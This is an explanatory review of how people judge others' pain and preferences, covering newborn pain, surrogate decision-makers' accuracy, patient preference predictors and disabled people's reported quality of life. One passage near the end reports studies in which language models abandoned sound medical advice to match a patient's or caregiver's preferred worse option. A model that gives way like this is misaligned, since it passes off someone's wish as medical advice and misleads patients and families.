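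The main obstacles to relieving newborns' pain are now the difficulty of treating it and of recognizing it, rather than disbelief that they feel it. The researchers stopped the morphine trial early because the drug caused breathing problems and showed no sign of reducing pain. *Perception of pain and distress in intubated and mechanically ventilated newborn infants* found that adults had difficulty noticing pain in these very sick babies and tended not to attribute the distress they did see to pain.

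In 2015, researchers in Oxford scanned the brains of adults and of sleeping babies less than a week old while poking their feet with a rod. Felton reports that 18 of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults also became active in the babies. This makes it hard to argue that newborns' reaction is confined to the spinal cord. But activity in the same regions does not guarantee the same experience, and Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain* still treats it as unknown whether newborns feel pain quite as adults do.

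### The reasons for doubt, one at a time

Newborns can't say that something hurts, so every measure of their pain is indirect, as Cobo Andrade (2022) points out in a thesis on measuring it. Their inability to speak has no bearing on whether they are in pain, just as it wouldn't for an adult who can't speak. Indirect evidence can still be good. Trained listeners, for example, can reliably tell a cry of pain from one of hunger or fear.

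The claim about the nervous system drew the wrong conclusion from a fact. Many of a newborn's nerves lack a full coat of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals, but adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows a signal, and the shorter distance it travels in a baby can more than offset the delay. Anand and Hickey cite studies showing that fibres carrying sensory signals connect to the cortex between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. The premise about the cortex was therefore false for a baby born at term, though it is a more serious consideration for a fetus at 18 weeks.

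Some doctors also theorized that nature protects babies from the pain of birth. Newborns do have three to five times as much beta-endorphin, a natural opioid, in their blood as resting adults. But in adults, beta-endorphin relieves pain only when its concentration in the fluid around the brain is 10,000 times the highest ever recorded in newborns.

The argument from memory fails for a different reason. Adults don't remember operations they had as newborns (although Chamberlain believes, based on anecdotes, that some do), but someone who will forget a pain tomorrow still wants it to stop today. Memory does matter to whether pain does lasting harm, but it was doubtful that newborns forget pain completely, since circumcised babies behaved differently for a day or more and so must have retained something. One version of the argument held that babies have to build up memories before they can perceive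 pain at all. That would have made memory relevant, but nobody had good evidence for it.

Doctors had reason to worry about the risk from anaesthetics. The Harvard Crimson's *Deep Anaesthesia Safe For Infants* notes that older drugs for deep anaesthesia often caused heart and breathing problems in infants, and a doctor in 1950 could easily have killed a frail baby with them. By 1981 the worry had weakened, because Robinson and Gregory had shown that premature babies could tolerate opioid anaesthesia. The risk was a reason to withhold a drug but no reason to think that the baby felt nothing, though believing that must have made withholding the drug easier.

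### Morgan's Canon and its critics

Calling a cry a reflex looks like scientific caution. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave the best-known statement of this caution in the 1890s. His rule, now called Morgan's Canon, is to prefer lower mental processes to higher ones when either would explain what an animal does. Morgan was reacting to colleagues such as George Romanes, who collected stories of clever animals and took them at face value. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate, which looked like insight to anyone who saw only the finished trick. Morgan had watched Tony's many earlier attempts and knew that trial and error could explain it.

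The Canon works well there because Morgan had evidence for the simpler explanation, but it is a poor substitute for evidence. Someone determined to see reflexes can interpret almost any single piece of behaviour as one, as Genzmer did with the babies' wet eyes. Critics also complain that Morgan gave no clear test of which processes are "higher". He did later allow complex explanations for a species that has shown independent signs of high intelligence.

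The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for rejecting in advance the possibility that animals share traits with humans. He argues that there are two kinds of simplicity. Following the Canon means assuming the simpler mental process. But if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler in evolutionary terms to suppose that the same process is at work in both. This argument should be even stronger for newborns, who belong to our own species. However, it can't settle when pain begins, because an eight-week embryo is also human.

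The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss use *anthropectomy* for the mistake of denying an animal a human trait that it has. Anthropomorphism is the opposite mistake, crediting an animal with a human trait it lacks. Andrews and Huss object to assuming that an animal lacks a trait until someone proves otherwise. To do so is to treat anthropomorphism as the worse mistake, and they see no general reason why it should be.

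Ordinary intuition isn't a reliable guide either, even when people feel certain. Jill Lawson said she would never have believed a doctor who told her that infants don't feel pain, and she was right. But many dog owners are just as sure that a guilty look means their dog feels guilty.

### What each mistake costs

A stricter rule for recognising pain produces fewer false alarms but misses more real pain. Suppose 50 of 100 babies are in pain. Two signs, a grimace and a racing heart, each appear in 80% of the babies in pain and 20% of the others, independently of each other. A strict doctor diagnoses pain only when both signs are present, and a lenient one when either is. In the table, the less serious mistake has a weight of 1 and the more serious one has a weight of 10.

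| Rule | Babies whose pain the doctor misses | Babies the doctor wrongly thinks are in pain | Total cost if missing pain is worse | Total cost if a false alarm is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 18 | 2 | 182 | 38 |
| Either sign | 2 | 18 | 38 | 182 |

Both doctors make 20 mistakes. Which of them does less harm depends entirely on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a general rule to be cautious doesn't settle which kind to avoid. Better evidence would help both doctors. A single sign that appeared in 96% of babies in pain and 4% of the others would leave only two mistakes of each kind.

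The strict rule is defensible when a false alarm leads to dangerous treatment, as it did when the only strong anaesthetics might stop a baby's heart. It also suits a researcher testing whether a dog understands rules, because an owner who wrongly believes it does may punish it for breaking a rule it never understood. The lenient rule is better when pain relief is safe and cheap and the alternative is surgery on a conscious patient. In either case, the doctor can judge how likely pain is separately from deciding whether to give the drug. A doctor in 1950 could have thought pain very likely and still withheld ether because of its risks.

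Anand's results suggested that withholding strong anaesthesia during major surgery was itself physically dangerous. If anaesthesia prevents complications worse than its own risks, a doctor should give it even to a baby who might feel nothing. Anand and Hickey could therefore recommend treating newborns as humanely as anyone else while leaving open the question of subjective pain.

Doctors now face a harder version of the choice when they operate on fetuses. *Fetal Pain* puts the number of these operations in the United States at about 1,500 a year. Stress hormones rise sharply in some fetuses when a needle enters their bodies, including at 23 weeks, when the connections to the cortex are still forming.

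## Relatives and doctors predicting what patients want

Unlike a newborn, a patient in a coma could usually say what he wanted until recently, and he may have a wife or a son who has known him for decades. If he has not appointed anyone to decide for him, most American states tell doctors to turn to his next of kin. This person, the surrogate, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment.

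An unconscious patient can't say whether his surrogate predicted his wishes correctly, so researchers question people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness to a patient, ask which treatments he would accept, and separately ask the surrogate to predict his answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, breathes with a machine and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

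Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies. The studies used 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than legal next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. Surrogates may be less accurate in real decisions, when they are frightened and also have to absorb the medical facts.

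### What the agreement rate leaves out

A coin toss would be right on half of yes-or-no questions, so 68% accuracy suggests modest knowledge of the patient. Predictors may know even less than that, because most patients give the same answer to many of these questions.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, along with the relatives or friends who had come with them. The patients, none of whom was there for a stroke, had to imagine having one. The first question offered tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, or no treatment. The second offered tPA or a procedure to remove the clot. The other two asked whether the patient would join a trial of an experimental treatment or take tPA. One trial would assign patients to the treatments in equal numbers, while the other, an adaptive trial, would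 assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. Over all four questions, the relatives and friends agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time.

They agreed on the first question 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise if the two sets of answers were unrelated:

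kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On the first question, 97.5% of both patients and surrogates said yes. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 95.06% of pairs (0.975 × 0.975) and both would say no in 0.06%. Chance agreement is therefore about 95.1%, and kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

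| Choice | Surrogates who were right | Score for always giving the commoner answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| tPA or adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

On all four questions, someone who knew only what most patients wanted would have beaten the people who knew the patient.

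Bryant and colleagues object that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They also report AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.96 on the first question. They are right to distrust the exact value of kappa, because only five patients refused the drug and surrogates identified one of them. If one more of the surrogates' predictions of refusal had been correct, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.38.

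Which number matters depends on the purpose. The 96% figure can reassure a hospital that wants to know whether stroke patients will mostly get the treatment they want. But the law relies on relatives because they are supposed to know how a particular patient differs from others, and the study provides little evidence that they do.

The surrogates didn't seem to realise how often they were wrong. On average, they rated their certainty between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10. The 7.5 was for the adaptive trial, where they were right about half the time. When they were wrong about the standard trial, they usually erred towards refusal. In 34 of the 52 disagreements, the surrogate refused a trial that the patient would have joined.

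*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2009 study of 267 people with cognitive impairment and their carers. The carers generally knew which values were important to the person they looked after, but they significantly underestimated how important 16 of the 24 values were.

### Preference misdiagnosis

In *Patients' Preferences Matter*, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue that doctors have to make two diagnoses, one of the disease and one of what the patient would choose if fully informed. They call a mistake in the second a preference misdiagnosis. Their example is Susan, who is 78, has heart failure and agrees to a mastectomy because her surgeon insists. Afterwards she learns that a friend of the same age took hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan would have chosen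 that too, but she tells nobody. The hospital would have investigated if a laboratory had mixed up her biopsy, but her surgeon never learns of this mistake and has no reason to act differently next time.

Mulley and colleagues report that doctors believe 71% of breast cancer patients rate keeping their breast as a top priority, when only 7% do. They also report that doctors believe 96% of patients considering chemotherapy give top priority to living as long as possible, when 59% do.

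These figures come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), whose surveys had an average of 17 patients and 21 health professionals each. An earlier conference abstract, *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), appears to give the exact numbers. Fifteen patients and 14 professionals answered the questions about surgery, and 17 patients and 27 professionals answered those about drug treatment after surgery. Each person rated a list of considerations and picked the three most important.

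Each percentage matches a whole number of people in these groups. Ten of 14 is 71%, one of 15 is 7%, 26 of 27 is 96% and ten of 17 is 59%. So the 7% is probably one woman, and the 71% is probably the share of professionals who put keeping the breast in their own top three, not any doctor's estimate of how many patients would. If all 14 professionals had thought that a bare majority of patients cared about keeping the breast, all 14 might have picked it, and the result would have been 100% even though each of them believed the figure was close to 51%.

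A gap between ten of 14 and one of 15 is still too large to put down to chance, but these were not random samples. *Measuring decision quality* (Lee, Wetschler and colleagues, 2014) describes the 17 patients in the drug-treatment survey as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. In a much larger survey about surgery, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) contacted 440 women about two and a half years after their decision and asked them to choose their top three goals. At least 30% chose each goal on the list except avoiding the hassle of radiation, so at least 30% chose keeping the breast. Hindsight may have affected their answers, but 7% is clearly not a reliable figure for breast cancer patients in general.

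The small survey suggests that professionals overestimated how much some things mattered to patients and underestimated others. Looking natural when naked was very or extremely important to 46% of patients, but 71% of professionals rated it that highly. For avoiding a prosthesis, the figures were 77% of patients and 28% of professionals. Preserving fertility was rated not important by 87% of patients and only 4% of professionals, possibly because most of the patients were past childbearing age while the professionals had younger women in mind.

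The choices patients make once they understand their options are better evidence of preference misdiagnosis. Mulley and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Toronto in which 75% of patients with stable chest pain preferred a procedure on their arteries, compared with 58% of those who used a decision aid, a tool explaining the options and their effects. In a British trial for abnormal bleeding from the uterus, information and an interview about preferences reduced the rate of surgery from 48% to 38%. In a study of back pain, better information reduced the share choosing surgery from 47% to 32% among patients with a herniated disc, which tends to get better by itself, but raised it from 29% to 39% among patients with spinal stenosis, which doesn't.

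These studies show only that patients were badly informed. A doctor might still have read an uninformed wish accurately. But on this definition, the doctor's task is to infer what the patient would want if well informed, and a patient's request can be a poor guide to that. In one American study, nearly 90% of patients having a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery wrongly thought it would lower their risk of a heart attack. Medical need isn't a good guide either. When Canadian experts used medical information alone to pick candidates for joint replacement, only 8% to 15% of those candidates wanted the operation after a standard conversation about it.

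Mulley and Elwyn both had professional ties to organisations that develop decision aids, and their summary is more favourable to the aids than some of the evidence is. They emphasise that 40% fewer men wanted prostate surgery once they understood its sexual side effects. They add in a footnote that a later British trial found an increase in surgery, though it was too small to be conclusive.

### Whose wishes the errors match

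*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), by the same three authors, warns doctors against asking themselves "What would I do in this situation?", because the patient may value the risks and benefits differently. Asking this is *projection*, and surrogates seem to do it too. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatment* (Fagerlin and colleagues, 2001) found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own treatment wishes than to the patients'.

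Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, studied cases where surrogates had wrongly predicted what seriously ill patients wanted. In 144 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient would want resuscitation, and 62.5% of these predictions matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, and 88.4% of these predictions matched what the surrogate wanted.

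But a daughter may want something different for her father than she would want for herself. She might refuse a ventilator for herself but want one for him because she can't bear to lose him. In *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making*, Tunney and Ziegler (2015) write that a surrogate may simulate the patient's wishes, project her own onto him, choose what she thinks is good for him, or serve her own interests. They suggest that people consider all four and weight each according to factors such as how serious the decision is and whether they will have to justify it. The errors that Marks and Arkes counted could come from surrogates projecting their own wishes or from concern for the patient's good, and their measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

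Doctors' errors can't all be projection either, because a doctor who projected his own preferences would recommend the treatment he would choose for himself. Mulley and colleagues cite a 2011 study which found that doctors often recommend one treatment to patients and choose another for themselves.

Studying only the wrong predictions also hides how often projection leads to right ones. Suppose 100 surrogates all predict that the patient wants what they themselves want, and 80 of them happen to share the patient's wish. The 20 wrong predictions all match the surrogates' own wishes, so projection seems to explain every error, but the 80 right predictions match them too. Surrogates who instead guessed at random between two options would be right only about half the time.

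### When projection helps

Whether projection is a mistake depends on how alike the two people are. Suppose that x is the surrogate's own preference for aggressive treatment and y is the patient's. Both are on scales with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The surrogate predicts that the patient's preference is w times her own. If w is 1, she projects fully. If w is 0, she ignores herself and predicts that the patient is average. Her mean squared error is the average of (y − wx)². Since x² and y² both average 1 and xy averages r, this works out as:

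mean squared error = 1 − 2wr + w²

The error is smallest when w = r, where it equals 1 − r². Full projection gives an error of 2 − 2r. Ignoring oneself gives an error of 1, so full projection is better only if r is greater than 0.5.

| Correlation between surrogate and patient | Error if she ignores herself | Error if she projects fully | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
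| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |

Projection can therefore be reasonable. For a husband and wife who agree about most things, full projection is almost as good as the ideal weighting. It becomes a mistake when observers give their own preferences the same high weight in predicting those of someone quite different, such as a stranger from another culture or, if the observer is an AI, a human. When the correlation between the observer's and patient's preferences is 0.2, full projection is much worse than assuming the patient is average, and even giving one's own preference the ideal weight hardly helps.

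By this formula, a surrogate who knew only that she and the patient were somewhat alike would do best to predict r times her own preference. Her predictions would then correlate perfectly with her own wishes but only at r with the patient's, so even an ideal surrogate in this position would show the pattern Fagerlin and colleagues found. The finding is disappointing because relatives ought to have other evidence about the patient after decades together, and the more of it they have, the less weight their own preferences deserve.

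The formula makes ignoring oneself look better than it is by assuming that surrogates know what the average patient wants, which many don't. It also favors projection by assuming that surrogates and patients have the same average preference. If surrogates on average want d standard deviations more treatment than patients do, and don't allow for this, the error from full projection rises by d². With a correlation of 0.8 and a difference of one standard deviation, the error is 1.4 instead of 0.4, which is worse than ignoring oneself. Such a difference is plausible when healthy people judge for sick ones, as they often do about life with a disability.

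To test whether surrogates project too much, researchers would need to know what each surrogate wants for herself, what she predicts the patient wants, and what the patient actually wants. They would need this for every pair, including those where the surrogate was right. They could then compare the weight surrogates give their own preferences with the weight that would make their predictions most accurate.

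### Talking about it beforehand

Studies disagree about whether relatives predict patients' wishes more accurately when patients have discussed them. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded from their review that they don't, but the studies that Clayton and colleagues tabulate have mixed results. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were significantly more accurate. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. But two analyses of 2,750 pairs, published in 2008 and 2009, found no such benefit. In the 2008 analysis, surrogates were less uncertain when patients had discussed their preferences, but they made no fewer errors.

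None of these four studies assigned people to have the conversation, so families who talk may differ in other ways from families who don't. The larger samples deserve more weight, but the 1998 study asked specifically about detailed conversations, and a vague remark such as "I wouldn't want to be a vegetable" may not help much to predict whether someone would accept antibiotics. Two small experiments on particular kinds of help had more encouraging results. In one with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened while the patient discussed values with a researcher predicted better than those who didn't. In the other, with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard a verbal description.

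Experience with life-sustaining treatments may not help surrogates predict what patients want. In the 1998 study, the odds of a correct prediction were less than half as high for surrogates with this experience as for those without it. Perhaps they were remembering someone else's illness, though the study can't show that.

### Predicting from other patients

If surrogates often do no better than someone who knows what most people want, doctors might consult the statistics directly. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a deliberately crude rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios for which they had suitable data, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%.

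The scenarios were easier than average, which is why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%. Many described the patient's chances only in words, so the researchers had to classify those chances as good or bad. The tie is still remarkable, because the rule gives the same answer for every patient in a scenario. Its kappa within any scenario is therefore zero. The relatives' other errors cancelled out whatever they gained from knowing the patient.

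In one of the surveys behind the rule, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Because the rule predicts the majority's preference, it is always wrong about people who would want this, and some religious and cultural groups are likely to be overrepresented among them. A fuller version, now usually called a patient preference predictor, would take account of characteristics such as age and religion, as far as the data showed that they mattered.

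Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, asked 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else what they thought of using these predictors. Twenty-one supported it if it made surrogates more accurate. Some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors would be biased against minorities. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. A more accurate prediction doesn't help patients whose surrogates aren't trying to follow their wishes. Participants also tended to think that surrogates should control how decisions are made, including whether to use a predictor, even if the patient would have wanted something else.

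Philosophers have raised a different objection. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares using these predictors to convicting a defendant merely because most people in his group are guilty. In both cases, the evidence is about the group rather than the individual, even if the conclusion is probably right.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposes a predictor that would partly meet this objection. A language model would be trained on the patient's own writing, medical records and other material specific to him, so that its prediction of his choice rested on evidence about him. But most people write little about ventilators, and what they do write usually dates from when they were well. Where the material gives no guidance, the model may predict what people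 in general would say, in an answer that still sounds personal. To show that it had learned something about the individual, the model would have to identify patients who disagree with the majority, which relatives in the stroke study mostly failed to do.

Two papers test how language models respond to stated preferences, which is an easier task than predicting unstated ones. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gives models from four developers a clinical case, adds a sentence about what the patient values, and measures how aggressive a treatment each model recommends. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests cases where the person asking for advice prefers a worse option. When patients expressed such a preference, the rate at which models switched their advice rose from 14.5% to 45.3% by the fifth turn of the conversation. When caregivers did, it rose from 15.2% to 44.7%. The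 models gave way to caregivers' preferences about as often as to patients' own. A daughter who asks a model about her father's treatment could therefore be given her own preference as medical advice.

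## Quality of life with a disability, as judged by others

A relative who predicts whether a patient would want a ventilator is partly guessing what the patient's life would be like afterwards. Many doctors expect life with a serious disability to be worse than life without one. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties. Of the 714 who completed it (a response rate of 61%), 82.4% rated the overall quality of life of people with significant disability as "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of people without disability.

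Familiarity with disability made little difference. Among doctors who had a significant disability themselves or in their family, 84% gave one of these answers, compared with 82% of the others. Doctors who had graduated from medical school at least 20 years earlier answered much like more recent graduates.

Such beliefs can affect care. Drawing on earlier interviews with disabled patients, Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who assumed that disabled women with early breast cancer would prefer a mastectomy because they cared little about their appearance. Other doctors refused pain relief for procedures on the lower body because they wrongly thought nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury.

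### Are the doctors wrong?

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would think their daily lives undesirable.

The two percentages don't conflict. The doctors were asked only to compare disabled people's lives with the average, and a group in which just over half the people report a good life could still be worse off than average. The 82.4% also combines doctors who think disabled people's lives are slightly worse with those who think they are much worse. According to *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, a 2025 review, disabled people generally rate their quality of life as high as other people do or only slightly lower. If it is slightly lower, the doctors who answered "a little worse"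 were right about the average.

Nobody seems to have repeated the doctors' survey in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on how disabled people rate their own lives has mixed results. *Comparing factors influencing wellbeing in young adults with aphasia* (2025) found that young adults with language disorders reported about the same wellbeing as their peers. *Moving toward wellbeing* (2025) found that 45% of physically disabled people in Saudi Arabia had a good or very good quality of life and 25% had a poor or very poor one. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* (2025) cites evidence that disabled people are significantly less happy than others.

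Asking about a particular condition gives clearer evidence of error. *Surrogate Wars* reports that 92% of people with a spinal cord injury said they were glad to be alive, while only 18% of physicians expected to feel that way if they had a severe one. It cites Iezzoni and colleagues for these figures, but their article doesn't contain them. The figures probably come from a 1994 survey of emergency care staff by Gerhart and colleagues. People who died soon after their injuries could not answer, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 74 points.

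### A week of moods on dialysis

People may say they are happy because they don't want to seem to complain, or because they remember the good moments best. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, reduced both problems by asking people about their mood many times a day. They compared 49 patients with kidney failure to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours, three times a week.

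Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at a random time, usually once in each 90-minute period of the day, and the person rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). At the end of the week, the researchers asked both groups to estimate their mood in a typical week and to imagine living as a dialysis patient. They also asked the patients to imagine never having had kidney disease.

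| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood was small enough to be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only differences of 0.23 or more, so dialysis may lower mood a little. But the patients felt good on average, although the healthy people had on average expected to feel bad on dialysis.

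Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful patients may have been more willing. To check for this, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and 79% of the recipients answered. Their average was 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70. Each gave only one overall rating, a weaker measure than the participants' week of readings, but the results give no sign that the participants were unusually happy.

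### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being ...* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. Of these, 47 (72%) rated their wellbeing at zero or above on a scale from −5 to +5, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

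Because of the missing answers, the share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone without a usable answer was unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. The true figure may well be lower than 72%, because people in more pain were less likely to answer the quality-of-life questions. Many people also needed a carer's help to reply, which may have discouraged complaints. Still, at least 47 people in a condition that many would think unbearable did not rate their lives as bad.

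People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy people may have died sooner. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013, and nearly 75% of them reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. The follow-up leaves out anyone who died in between, but it shows that many survivors stay content.

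Only half of the happy group in the French survey wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Someone may find life good and still not want to risk surviving in a worse state. A doctor who inferred from a locked-in patient's happiness that the patient wanted resuscitation would therefore be wrong about half the time. A patient's wellbeing is evidence about their preferences, but the doctor still has to ask whether they want the treatment.

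### States that some people call worse than death

Doctors' expectations matter most when they and parents decide whether to keep a very premature baby alive. *Differences in Preferences for Neonatal Outcomes Among Health Care Professionals* (Saigal, Stoskopf and colleagues, 1999) is based on interviews with 742 people in Canada: 100 doctors who specialised in newborns, 103 nurses, 264 adolescents and 275 of their parents. Just over half of the adolescents had weighed about a kilogram or less at birth.

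The interviewers used the standard gamble, which offers a choice between living in some state of health for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill. Someone who would take the treatment only if it had at least an 80% chance of success gives the state a value of 0.8, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Among the professionals, 64% considered at least one of the four or five states described worse than death, as did 45% of the parents.

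The adolescents gave the most severe disabilities higher values than the professionals did. But *Parents and health care professionals don't always agree*, a summary of the study, reports that the adolescents gave milder disabilities lower values than either the professionals or the parents did. A greater fear of death among the adolescents can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised all their values. The pattern also doesn't fit the idea that professionals simply think every disability is worse than young people do.

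The study shows that a doctor who assumed a family shared his values would tend to rate severe disability as worse than the family does. It doesn't show that the professionals misjudged anyone's life, because the states were hypothetical and many of the adolescents had been born at a normal weight.

### Why healthy people expect misery

One proposed cause is that people asked to imagine an illness think about what it would take away, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. Someone imagining dialysis may picture the machine and the strict diet, but not the conversations and television programmes that would stay much the same. This explanation is plausible, but Riis and colleagues cite two studies that count against it for these forecasts.

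Their own results fit better with a failure to foresee adaptation. The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, quoted in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), distinguishes three processes. In adaptation, a person finds another way to do something, such as wheeling to the shops instead of walking. In coping, they lower their expectations and are satisfied with going half a mile when they used to want to go ten. In accommodation, they learn to value other things. A healthy person imagining paralysis may picture losing the ability to walk while keeping all their present habits and goals.

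Even people who have adapted seem to underestimate how much. The dialysis patients thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, but healthy people averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients imagined the joy of being cured, which would fade, rather than an ordinary healthy life.

People make the same mistake about their own future treatment. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, report that patients often say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became disabled, because they can't imagine coping. Once disabled, they are often more willing to accept invasive treatments with limited benefits, though some change in the other direction and choose comfort. A healthy person writing instructions for her later self is therefore also judging disability from the outside, and may misjudge what she will want.

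The third explanation is that patients use the scale differently. After years of illness, they might call a mood "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". The patients' 1.16 could be a sign of this, since they might be rating an ordinary healthy mood higher than healthy people do.

To estimate how much this would matter, suppose that patients are right about how they would feel if healthy, and that they add the same amount to every rating. The 1.16 they predicted for themselves if healthy would then describe the same mood that healthy people rated 0.83, so patients add 0.33. Subtracting 0.33 from their measured mood of 0.70 gives 0.37 on the healthy people's scale. In that case dialysis does make people less happy, but the healthy people's forecast of −0.38 is still much too low.

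Other evidence also counts against the scale explanation. Riis and colleagues found in earlier work that the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined. In the locked-in survey, +5 meant the best period of the person's life before the illness and −5 the worst period ever, which makes it harder for patients to give a high rating just by comparing themselves with other patients.

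Patients may also interpret the question differently. *A Matter of Taste*, a study of people with motor neurone disease and a feeding tube, argues that they answer questions about quality of life by naming the good things they still experience, and that they take their disability as a given instead of subtracting it. If so, patients can rate their quality of life highly and still think the disability has made their lives worse.

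### Could contented people be mistaken?

An observer could accept all these measurements and still object that disabled people are content only because they have given up hoping for more. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained* mentions a blunt version, the "happy slave" who doesn't know any better.

Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox's opinion is poor evidence about the grapes, because it would have formed the same opinion however sweet they were. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't know why its preference changed, from people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

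The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. If very deprived people learn to want little, a government that measures welfare by satisfaction will underestimate their needs. Martha Nussbaum responded with a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. On her view, people who lack one of these are missing something important even if they don't complain.

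Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that observers often misidentify adaptive preferences. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be as hungry as he is, and may be giving up food to keep his support. If so, her choice shows how few options she has, but is weak evidence of how much she values eating. Khader is suspicious of a preference only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. She takes that suspicion as a reason to talk to the person, and wants people from different cultures to work out together what basic flourishing includes.

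Elizabeth Barnes objects specifically to using the argument to discount disabled people's testimony. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she defends the view that a physical disability doesn't by itself make someone worse off, although the way other people treat disabled people often does. Someone who dismisses a disabled person's contentment as adaptive assumes that disability is a misfortune, like hunger, when that person's testimony was supposed to help settle whether it is one.

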